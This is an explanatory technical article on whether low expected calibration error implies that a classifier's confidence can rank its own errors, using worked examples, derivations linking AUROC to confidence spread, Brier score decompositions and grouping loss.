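# Does low calibration error mean a classifier can tell which inputs it will get wrong?

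## What calibration error and error ranking measure

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray as healthy or diseased. Most current classifiers are neural networks that compute a raw score for each class, then use the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability usually serves as its confidence in the prediction.

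People use a classifier's confidence for different purposes. A doctor looking at one X-ray wants to know how often the model's predictions are right when it gives them 80% confidence, and calibration error bears on that question. An editor who has time to recheck only a hundred of a thousand machine-labelled articles wants to know which labels are wrong, and error ranking bears on that. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that agreement between confidence and accuracy in aggregate does not establish which individual predictions deserve trust, and that deployed systems need this information. Whether the argument holds depends on what calibration error and error ranking measure.

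### Calibration and its error

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence p, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with that confidence are correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions, each with confidence 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right, but not if only four are. Because the definition depends only on the fraction correct at each confidence, it doesn't matter which seven of the ten are right.

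Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses all departures from this ideal into one number. In principle it is the average, over all inputs, of the gap between the confidence a prediction received and the accuracy of predictions with that confidence. A finite test set rarely holds enough predictions at any exact confidence to measure their accuracy, so researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compare averages within each:

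$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, B_m is the set of predictions whose confidence falls in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their mean confidence. The best possible ECE is zero. Papers report ECE either as a fraction or in percentage points, so 0.03 and 3 points are the same result.

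### Error ranking

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, formulated the problem of detecting a classifier's errors in what became the usual way. They separated a trained classifier's correct test predictions from its wrong ones and measured how well the highest softmax probability distinguished the two groups. Their main metric was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The error-detection AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one.

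AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86%, but the AUROC was 0.97 because the correct predictions generally had even higher confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the corresponding figures were 80% and 0.93. For comparison, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) note in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that the AUROC for people's confidence in their own answers tends to be between 0.6 and 0.75 in psychological studies.

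High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good error ranking either. In the experiments of *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, the most accurate of four baseline methods scored 0.767 on accuracy but only 0.584 on error detection.

Especially in medicine, an unqualified "AUROC" usually means how well a model's scores separate the classes, rather than how well its confidence separates correct predictions from errors. This task AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient in which the diseased patient gets the higher disease score, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model examines 100 patients of each kind. It gives a disease score of 0.9 to 90 of the diseased patients and 10 of the healthy ones, and 0.1 to everyone else. Of the 10,000 pairs, the diseased patient scores higher in 8,100 and ties in 1,800, so the task AUROC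 is 0.90. The model diagnoses 180 of the 200 patients correctly, and its confidence is always 0.9, since a disease score of 0.1 means 90% confidence in health. Its ECE is therefore 0. But because every confidence is equal, the output doesn't distinguish the 20 misdiagnosed patients from the rest, and the error-detection AUROC is 0.5. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) writes the error-detection AUROC with a subscript f, for failures, and uses the absolute value of the model's margin as the confidence.

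### Three models with the same accuracy

Three hypothetical models each classify 800 of the same 1,000 test inputs correctly. Each model therefore has 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. ECE uses ten equal bins throughout.

Model A gives confidence 0.8 to each of 1,000 inputs and classifies 800 of them correctly. All the predictions fall in one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.8, so ECE is 0. All 160,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

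Model B gives 0.95 to 600 inputs, of which it gets 570 right, and 0.575 to the other 400, of which it gets 230 right. Since 570/600 = 0.95 and 230/400 = 0.575, both gaps vanish and ECE is again 0. For the AUROC, count pairs:

- The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 570 × 170 = 96,900 pairs.
- The two tie in 570 × 30 + 230 × 170 = 56,200 pairs.
- The wrong prediction has the higher confidence in 230 × 30 = 6,900 pairs.

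Counting ties as half gives (96,900 + 28,100)/160,000 = 0.781.

Model C assigns confidence 0.65 to every correct prediction and 0.55 to every wrong one. The bin from 0.6 to 0.7 holds 800 predictions with accuracy 1 and confidence 0.65, a gap of 0.35. The bin from 0.5 to 0.6 holds 200 with accuracy 0 and confidence 0.55, a gap of 0.55. ECE is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.39, which indicates very poor calibration. The AUROC is 1, because every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one.

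An editor who can recheck a hundred labels would find 20 errors on average with Model A, because the choice of labels is arbitrary. With Model B, a hundred labels from the low-confidence group would contain 42 or 43 errors. With Model C, all hundred would be errors. Real classifiers can come close to Model B in how many errors their low-confidence predictions contain. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) ranked the predictions of a sentiment classifier on Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian news. The classifier was wrong on 13.2% of all test items and on 42.2% of the tenth in which it had least confidence. Across the paper's datasets and subsets, excluding one with only fifteen items, ECE ranged from 3.0 to 9.8 points and error-detection AUROC from 0.657 to 0.822.

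### Letting a model abstain

In selective classification, the model declines to answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, instead of sending doubtful cases to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs the model still answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and, if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, raises the risk too. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plotted selective risk against coverage for a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. The network erred on about 29% of images when it answered all of them and on about 6% when it answered only the half it was most confident about.

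The area under this risk–coverage curve, AURC, summarises it in one number. To compute it, sort the predictions from most to least confident, find the error rate among the top one, the top two, the top three and so on to the end, and average those rates. Lower is better, but even a perfect ordering cannot reach zero, because at full coverage the model must answer the inputs it gets wrong. If r is the overall error rate, a perfect ordering has zero risk until coverage reaches 1 − r, and Geifman and colleagues show that its area is approximately

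$$r+(1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

They subtract this unavoidable part from AURC and name the remainder excess AURC, or E-AURC. It is zero for a perfect ordering.

All three models above have r = 0.2, for which the formula gives a minimum AURC of 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 = 0.021. Model C attains this minimum. With Model A, any subset of predictions is as good as any other, so the expected risk is 0.2 at every coverage and AURC is 0.2. With Model B, the risk stays at 0.05 until coverage reaches 0.6. Beyond that, predictions from the less accurate group are included, and the risk at coverage c is [0.03 + 0.425(c − 0.6)]/c, which rises to 0.2 at full coverage. The flat part of the curve contributes 0.030 to the area and the rising part 0.055, so AURC is 0.085.

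| Model | ECE | Error-detection AUROC | AURC | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.179 |
| B | 0 | 0.781 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| C | 0.39 | 1 | 0.021 | 0 |

These figures average over random orderings of tied predictions. Drawing a straight line between Model B's two thresholds would instead give an AURC of 0.080. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found one implementation that left tied predictions in their existing order, which adds noise, and another whose curve had no proper endpoint.

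AURC also depends on accuracy. A model that makes fewer errors tends to have a lower curve, however it orders them. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that an ensemble of networks can therefore look better at flagging failures than a single network merely because it fails less often. E-AURC, which subtracts the unavoidable part of AURC, only partly corrects for this. Galil and colleagues compare two models that each give the same confidence to every input, one right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Neither model ranks its errors, and both have an AUROC of 0.5, but their E-AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18. Researchers disagree about which metric is fairest when accuracies differ. Models A, B and C have the same accuracy, so the problem does not arise for them.

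### How far ECE depends on the bins

Model C's ECE of 0.39 depends partly on the use of ten bins. With four bins, the confidences 0.55 and 0.65 both fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.75, which has accuracy 0.8 and mean confidence 0.63. ECE drops to 0.17 because overconfidence on the wrong predictions cancels part of the underconfidence on the right ones. Merging bins can lower ECE in this way but never raise it, while splitting bins leaves fewer predictions in each and makes the measured accuracies noisier.

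Pavlovic calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.176 if a confidence of exactly 0.70 counts towards the lower bin, and 0.236 if it counts towards the upper one.

The cancellation in the nine-prediction example also occurs in full-sized tests. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and found a gap of only 2.15 points in the bin from 0.9 to 1. Within that bin, predictions with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 were right only half the time. The bin's overall gap was still small because most of its predictions had confidence above 0.98, where confidence was close to accuracy.

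Even when ECE is computed without bins, a tiny change in a model's predictions can change it sharply. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always in class 0 and the other always in class 1. A model that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 on both inputs has an ECE of 0. If those probabilities change to 0.499 for the class 0 input and 0.501 for the class 1 input, the model classifies perfectly, but its ECE rises to 0.499. It is also known that no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. Because of this result, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proposes a substitute based on comparing predictions with neighbouring confidences. Measured ECE also falls as the number of predictions in the test set grows, even if the model's calibration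 stays the same, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

In practice, binning often distorts ECE only modestly. Chidambaram and colleagues compared binned ECE with a smoothed version, free of such jumps, on pre-trained image classifiers and found nearly identical results. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which covers models that label every pixel of an image, varied the number of bins from 20 to 50. For most methods ECE changed little, and their ranking stayed the same. The number of bins is more likely to matter when confidences cluster on a few values, as they do when a language model states its confidence in round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Small differences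 between published ECEs therefore deserve little weight unless they were computed with the same bins and test sets.

### Reading a correlation between the two

Researchers test whether calibration error and error ranking are related across many models by ordering the models by ECE and by error-detection AUROC, then computing a rank correlation between the two orderings. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of raw values. Kendall's coefficient, in its simplest form, is the share of model pairs that the two orderings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite order. Both coefficients range from −1 to 1.

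Lower ECE is better and higher AUROC is better, so a negative correlation between them means that better-calibrated models also tend to rank their errors better. Models A, B and C show the opposite pattern. Their ECEs are 0, 0 and 0.39 and their AUROCs are 0.5, 0.781 and 1, which gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.87 and a Kendall coefficient of 0.67. The worst-calibrated model has the best ordering. These models are invented, so they are not evidence about real ones. Galil and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.44 across 523 image classifiers, so ECE and AUROC tend to improve together, but the correlation is far enough from −1 that in many pairs the model with the lower ECE orders its errors worse. Their charts plot the negative logarithm of ECE, so higher is better on both axes and the same relationship appears as an upward slope.

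## What calibration implies, mathematically, about ranking errors

Models A and C show that neither calibration nor a good error ranking guarantees the other. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about confidence in a language model's answers. But calibration does restrict the ranking. A calibrated model's error-detection AUROC follows exactly from its accuracy and the spread of its confidences. It cannot fall below 0.5, and in a two-class problem it cannot reach 1 unless the model makes no errors.

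### Counterexamples in both directions

Model A is calibrated only because its constant confidence equals its accuracy. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) call this "predicting the marginal" in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*. Their example is a two-class model that is right half the time and always reports 50%, which makes it no more useful than a coin flip. Task AUROC can also be at chance level when calibration error is zero. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) notes that a trivial model that predicts one class for everybody gets the best possible calibration error, 0.0%, and an AUROC of 0.5.

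If the model is rarely wrong, the constant doesn't have to match its accuracy closely for ECE to be low. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 99% confidence has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 3% it gets wrong.

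*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious case, in which all predictions of the same class get the same confidence. Suppose 70% of a model's "malignant" predictions and 80% of its "benign" ones are right on validation data, and someone replaces the model's confidences with 0.7 for every malignant prediction and 0.8 for every benign one. Calibration is now good, but a false alarm has the same confidence as a correct malignant prediction. If the model makes the two predictions equally often, the error-detection AUROC is 0.567, which is above chance only because benign predictions get higher confidence than malignant ones.

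A classifier can also rank its errors perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example of three predictions with confidences 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, of which only the last is wrong. The AUROC is 1. If the confidences were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the AUROC would still be 1, but ECE with ten bins would rise from 0.23 to 0.53. *The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026) compares two credit models that rank borrowers in the same order, one with accurate default probabilities and the other with overconfident ones. Both have the same Gini index, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Likewise, recalibration that preserves the order of the confidences can remove calibration error without changing the ranking.

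### The AUROC of a calibrated model

Let S be the confidence of a randomly chosen prediction and μ the model's accuracy. Draw two predictions independently and call their confidences S₁ and S₂. If the model is calibrated, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{E|S_1-S_2|}{4\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

E denotes an average over random draws, so E|S₁ − S₂| is the average gap between the confidences of two randomly drawn predictions. The proof has four steps.

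1. In a calibrated model, a prediction with confidence s is right with probability s and wrong with probability 1 − s. The average confidence therefore equals μ. Because the draws are independent, the probability that the first prediction is right and the second wrong is μ(1 − μ).
2. Let W be the probability that the first prediction is right, the second is wrong, and the first has the higher confidence. Let L be the same probability with the first having the lower confidence. Ties count half towards each. Then W + L = μ(1 − μ), and AUROC is W divided by μ(1 − μ).
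3. Consider two predictions with confidences a and b, where a is higher. The one with confidence a is right and the other wrong with probability a(1 − b). The reverse happens with probability b(1 − a). The difference is a − b, since the products cancel. W and L require the right prediction to be the first draw, which happens half the time, so W − L = ½E|S₁ − S₂|.
4. Adding the two equations and halving gives W = ½μ(1 − μ) + ¼E|S₁ − S₂|. Dividing by μ(1 − μ) gives the formula.

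Model A always reports 0.8, so the average gap is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. Model B reports 0.95 on 60% of inputs and 0.575 on the rest. Two random predictions fall in different groups with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and they differ by 0.375 when they do, so the average gap is 0.18. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.18/0.64 = 0.781, which matches the value found earlier by counting pairs.

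Among calibrated models with the same accuracy, the AUROC therefore depends only on how far apart the confidences are. ECE doesn't measure this spread, since it is zero for all of these models. Because the average gap between confidences can't be negative, a calibrated model never ranks its errors worse than chance, and it ranks them better than chance whenever its confidences vary.

Two calibrated models with the same accuracy can differ in how much less confident they are when wrong. According to *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019), a calibrated model's average confidence on its errors, divided by its average doubt (1 − S) on its correct predictions, equals the odds of being right. At 80% accuracy, those odds are 4 to 1. Model A's averages are 0.8 and 0.2, and Model B's are 0.631 and 0.158, so both ratios are 4. But Model A is as confident when wrong as when right, while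 Model B is on average 0.21 less confident when wrong.

#### Published forms of the identity

Statisticians have derived versions of this formula in medicine and insurance, usually for the task AUROC, where the algebra is the same but "has the disease" or "defaults" replaces "the prediction is right". Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, shows that the AUROC of a perfectly calibrated clinical risk model depends only on the distribution of risks in the population. If the risks are spread evenly over an interval of width δ, Stern's integral gives ½ + δ/(12μ(1 − μ)), where μ is now the average risk. The identity gives the same result, because two random points in such an interval are δ/3 apart on average. For several simple bell-like and flat distributions, Stern finds that the AUROC is close to ½ + 0.28 × SD/(μ(1 − μ)), where SD is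 the standard deviation of the risks. This rule is only approximate for other shapes, and would give Model B an AUROC of 0.82 instead of 0.78.

*Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration* (Wüthrich, 2022) derives the result from two versions of the Gini index. Economists use the first to measure income inequality. Applied to predictions, it is E|S₁ − S₂|/(2μ), which doesn't depend on the outcomes. The second, used in machine learning, measures how well predictions order the outcomes. Wüthrich proves that for calibrated predictions of a yes-or-no outcome, the machine-learning index equals the economists' index divided by 1 − μ. The machine-learning index also equals 2 × AUROC − 1, and setting the two expressions equal gives the identity.

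Wüthrich also proves that the true probability has a higher Gini index than any other calibrated predictor based on the same input data. In error detection, the true probability is the probability that the classifier is correct on a given input. A calibrated model that ranks inputs less well than this assigns the same confidence to some inputs with different probabilities of error.

The identity can also be used to test calibration. *The Gini-Bayes Connection* computes the Gini index that a model's probabilities would imply if they were correct, then compares it with the index measured on actual outcomes. In one example, the implied index is 0.282 and the measured index is 0.440. The model's probabilities are too close together, so they imply a worse ranking of borrowers than the model achieves.

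#### Models that are only nearly calibrated

Real models are never exactly calibrated, so it matters how quickly the identity breaks down. Write a(S) for the model's actual accuracy at confidence S. The proof above still works if a(S) replaces S as the probability of being right, and it gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{E\bigl[(a(S_1)-a(S_2))\,\mathrm{sgn}(S_1-S_2)\bigr]}{4\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where sgn is 1, 0 or −1 according to whether S₁ is higher than S₂, equal to it or lower. ECE without bins is the average distance between a(S) and S. Replacing both accuracies by confidences therefore changes the numerator by at most 2 × ECE, and the AUROC differs from the value in the identity by at most

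$$\frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{2\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

At 80% accuracy this is about 3.1 times the ECE, so an ECE of 0.03 allows the AUROC to be 0.09 higher or lower than the spread of confidences implies. At 95% accuracy the factor is 10.5, and the same ECE allows a difference of 0.32. A given ECE constrains the ranking less when the model is more accurate, because a small average error can account for most of the few wrong predictions.

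Binned ECE guarantees even less, since it can be zero with any ranking of correct and wrong predictions. Suppose a model is right on 85% of inputs and gives 0.853 to every correct prediction and 0.833 to every wrong one. All its predictions fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.85, so ECE with ten bins is 0. The AUROC is 1. If the model instead gives 0.847 to the correct predictions and 0.867 to the wrong ones, ECE is still 0, but the AUROC is also 0 because every error has higher confidence than every correct prediction. Neither version is calibrated, since the predictions at each confidence value are either all right or all wrong, and ECE without bins would be about 0.25 for both. Real classifiers are unlikely to be this extreme.

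### A ceiling for two-class problems

With two classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.5, so confidence lies between 0.5 and 1. For a given average confidence μ, the average gap between the confidences of two predictions is largest when every confidence is either 0.5 or 1. This is because |S₁ − S₂| is convex in each confidence, so replacing an intermediate confidence with a random choice between 0.5 and 1 that has the same average never reduces the average gap.

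For the average to be μ, a share 2(1 − μ) of the predictions must have confidence 0.5, and the remaining 2μ − 1 must have confidence 1. Two random predictions then differ by 0.5 with probability 4(1 − μ)(2μ − 1), so the average gap is 2(1 − μ)(2μ − 1). Putting this into the identity gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \frac32-\frac{1}{2\mu}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the ceiling on AUROC is 0.875. Among 1,000 predictions, the calibrated model that ranks errors best would give 600 a confidence of 1, all of them correct, and 400 a confidence of 0.5, half of them wrong. The 200 errors all have the lower confidence, but they tie with 200 correct predictions. The ceiling rises with accuracy, from 0.667 at 60% to 0.944 at 90% and 0.995 at 99%.

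Model C has an AUROC of 1 at 80% accuracy, which no calibrated two-class model can match. To be calibrated, it would have to give its wrong predictions a confidence of 0. But in a two-class problem, a probability of 0 for one class means a probability of 1 for the other, so the model would predict the other class and be right. A calibrated two-class model that makes errors therefore cannot rank all of them below all of its correct predictions.

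*Doubly Optimized Calibrated Support Vector Machine (DOC-SVM)* states the corresponding fact for the task AUROC. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and also separate the classes perfectly only if every prediction is exactly 0 or 1 and matches the outcome.

More classes leave more room. With K classes, the highest probability can be as low as 1/K, and the same argument gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\frac12+\frac{\mu-1/K}{2\mu(1-1/K)}.$$

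For ten classes and 80% accuracy, this limit is 0.986, close enough to 1 that it would rarely matter in practice. The limit also disappears if confidence isn't taken from the highest class probability. For example, a separate program that estimates whether a classifier is right can report a confidence of 0 without changing the classifier's answer.

So the AUROCs of two classifiers can't always be judged against the same maximum. A calibrated two-class model with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 is close to the highest AUROC it could have, while a perfectly calibrated ten-class model with the same accuracy and AUROC is much further below its maximum.

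### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and ranking together, at least in part. It is the average squared difference between a prediction and what happened. To apply it to a model's confidence, let Z be 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and average (Z − S)². Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into components in 1973. With a(S) again standing for the accuracy at confidence S, the split is

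$$E(Z-S)^2=\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[a(S)]}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{E\bigl(a(S)-S\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

We can derive it by writing Z − S as (Z − a(S)) + (a(S) − S), squaring, and averaging. The cross term averages to zero because the mean of Z at each confidence level is a(S). The average of (a(S) − S)² is the reliability term, and the average of (Z − a(S))² is E[a(S)(1 − a(S))], which equals μ(1 − μ) − Var[a(S)].

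Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy. Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, so it is zero if the model is equally accurate at all of them.

| Model | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
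| A | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.160 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.781 |
| C | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 1 |

Models A and C have almost the same Brier score, even though Model A's confidence is useless for finding errors and Model C's can be used to find all of them. Model C has the highest possible resolution, but its poor calibration raises its score by almost exactly as much as its resolution lowers it. Model B has the best Brier score of the three, which makes it a reasonable choice if both calibration and resolution matter. If the aim is only to decide which predictions to recheck, Model C is the better choice.

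For a calibrated model, the reliability term is zero and a(S) equals S. The Brier score is then μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of the confidences, a formula Stern also gives for clinical risks. Both the Brier score and the AUROC now depend on how spread out the confidences are. The Brier score uses the variance, which squares deviations and so gives a few extreme confidences more weight than the average gap used by the AUROC.

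Variance and the Gini index can therefore rank calibrated models differently. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) constructs two calibrated predictors of a quantity such as an insurance claim. One has almost eight times the variance of the other (335 against 43) but a lower Gini index (0.211 against 0.260). A smaller example, for classifiers, starts with two calibrated models that are both 80% accurate.

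- Model D gives 0.5 to a tenth of its predictions and 0.833 to the rest. Its resolution is 0.010, its Brier score 0.150 and its AUROC 0.594.
- Model E gives 0.72 to half its predictions and 0.88 to the other half. Its resolution is 0.0064, its Brier score 0.154 and its AUROC 0.625.

Model D has the better Brier score and Model E the better AUROC. Delong and Wüthrich prefer resolution because the Gini index in effect weights errors differently for each model it evaluates. That is a serious objection when the goal is to choose the best probabilities. But the AUROC measures how often an error will rank below a correct prediction, so it is the right metric for that question despite its faults as a general score.

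If a model isn't calibrated, its resolution doesn't measure ranking, because resolution ignores whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If Model C's two confidences were swapped, so that wrong predictions got 0.65 and correct ones 0.55, its resolution would still be 0.160, but its AUROC would be 0.

Better calibration does not have to worsen error ranking. Some researchers have read the decomposition as proof that it must, but Hebbalaguppe and colleagues reply that the two conflict only if the total error is held constant. This follows from the formula: when accuracy and Brier score are both fixed, a drop in the reliability term requires an equal drop in resolution. However, the Brier score can change. Going from Model A to Model B raises resolution while reliability stays at zero, so the Brier score falls.

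### A reported formula linking ECE and AUROC

Singh and colleagues report a formula that directly connects the two measures, in which a higher AUROC lowers ECE if average confidence stays the same. If the formula were right, better error ranking would automatically improve calibration, and the argument so far would need correcting.

Their derivation assumes that the model is overconfident in every bin. They support this with tests on four image datasets, where accuracy was no higher than confidence in 80 to 95 of 100 bins. Under the assumption, each absolute gap in the definition of ECE is just confidence minus accuracy, and the sum reduces to

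$$\mathrm{ECE}=E[C]-E[A],$$

where E[C] is the model's average confidence and E[A] its accuracy. This step is correct. It also contains nothing about ranking, since neither average depends on which predictions got the higher confidences.

The AUROC enters in the next step, through a result from earlier work on classifier metrics:

$$E[A]=\mu(1-\mu)(2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1)+\tfrac12.$$

Suppose one sets a threshold and labels every prediction above it "right" and every prediction below it "wrong". Here E[A] is the share of these labels that are correct, averaged over the possible thresholds, not the accuracy of the original classifier. If the classifier is 80% accurate, the right-hand side is at most 0.16 + 0.5 = 0.66, even with perfect ranking. No AUROC makes the two quantities equal once the classifier's accuracy exceeds about 71%. The reported link comes from substituting the classifier's accuracy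 for E[A].

Suppose we change Model A so that it always reports 0.9, and Model B so that it reports 1 instead of 0.95 and 0.75 instead of 0.575. Both models then have 80% accuracy, an average confidence of 0.9 and an ECE of 0.1. Both are overconfident in every bin they use, so they meet the overconfidence assumption. Their AUROCs are still 0.5 and 0.781, but the reported formula would require ECEs of 0.40 and 0.31.

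*Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2021) presents an earlier version of the argument, which makes the same substitution and assumes a single bin and overconfidence on average. In the paper's own measurements, a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 92.96%, an AUROC of 0.925 and an ECE of 0.054. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.983, and the formula gives an ECE of 0.43, eight times the measured value.

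## How average calibration hides unequal risk among inputs

Calibration determines the average accuracy of predictions that share a confidence, but not the chance that any one of them is right. For example, Model A gives every input a confidence of 0.8 and has an ECE of 0 and an error-detection AUROC of 0.5. Its correctness probability, the true probability that its prediction is right, could be 0.99 on half the inputs and 0.61 on the other half, which averages to 0.8. The confidence would then be 0.19 too low for every input in the first half and 0.19 too high for every input in the second.

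A score of 0.99 for the safer half and 0.61 for the risk-prone half would also have an ECE of 0. The scores of two random inputs would differ by 0.38 half the time, so the average gap would be 0.19, and the identity for calibrated models gives an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.19/0.64 = 0.797. Of 1,000 predictions, about 200 would be wrong, 195 of them in the risk-prone half. An editor who used this score to choose 100 labels to recheck would find about 39 errors, compared with 20 using Model A's score.

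Average calibration can hide unequal risk even when a classifier has the best possible accuracy. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, construct a two-class model that is calibrated and always predicts the likelier class, although its probability is wrong for every input. Such a model might give a class probability of 0.7 to two equally common kinds of input whose true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.85. Both are above 0.5, so the model still predicts the right class as often as possible. A neural network can easily have this problem because its last layer reduces many features to a weighted sum for each class. Inputs with the same sums get the same confidence, even if they differ in other ways that affect the risk of error.

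### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure these hidden differences with the grouping loss, which is the variance of correctness probability among inputs with the same confidence, averaged over all confidences. In the example it is 0.19² = 0.036. ECE cannot detect it, because ECE depends only on the average correctness probability at each confidence.

Grouping loss is one of three parts of the Brier score. With Z, S and a(S) as before (the outcome, the confidence and the accuracy at that confidence),

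$$E(Z-S)^2=\underbrace{E\bigl(a(S)-S\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{E\bigl(Q-a(S)\bigr)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

Calibration loss is the same as reliability in Murphy's split. Irreducible loss comes from outcomes that the input doesn't determine, and it remains even if the confidence equals Q. In the example, the Brier score of 0.160 is the sum of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.036 and an irreducible loss of 0.124. The better confidence score removes the grouping loss and increases resolution by the same amount.

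Nobody can observe Q directly, since each test prediction is simply right or wrong. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on grouping loss:

1. They divide the test predictions into 15 bins by confidence and split the data into two halves.
2. Within each bin, they use one half of the data to fit a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions where the classifier is right more or less often. The tree uses the features that the network computes just before its output.
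3. They measure the accuracy in each region on the other half. If a bin with accuracy 0.7 splits into two equal regions with accuracies 0.6 and 0.8, the variance between regions is 0.01.
4. They subtract the variance that chance alone would produce in small regions, and the variance that arises because each bin mixes slightly different confidences.

The result is a lower bound because a region can still contain inputs with different risks.

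The study tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The test images came from ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of those classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, classified 29% of them correctly. Recalibration cut its calibration loss from 0.017 to 0.000, but its estimated grouping loss rose slightly, from 0.036 to 0.039. Another network, ViT B-16, had similar accuracy. Before recalibration, its calibration loss was higher, at 0.044, but its estimated grouping loss was only about half as large, at 0.019. At the same confidence, the networks tended to be right more often on sketches than on embroidery or tattoos.

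On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same method found little or no grouping loss. A language model that matched questions to topics showed grouping loss on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but there was no evidence of any on the five topics included in that data. A lower bound near zero doesn't prove that grouping loss is absent. Still, the results suggest that risk varies more among inputs with the same confidence when those inputs differ from the training data.

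Recalibration based on confidence alone cannot reduce grouping loss, because inputs with the same confidence before recalibration still have the same confidence afterward. If recalibration merges confidence levels that had different accuracies, grouping loss rises.

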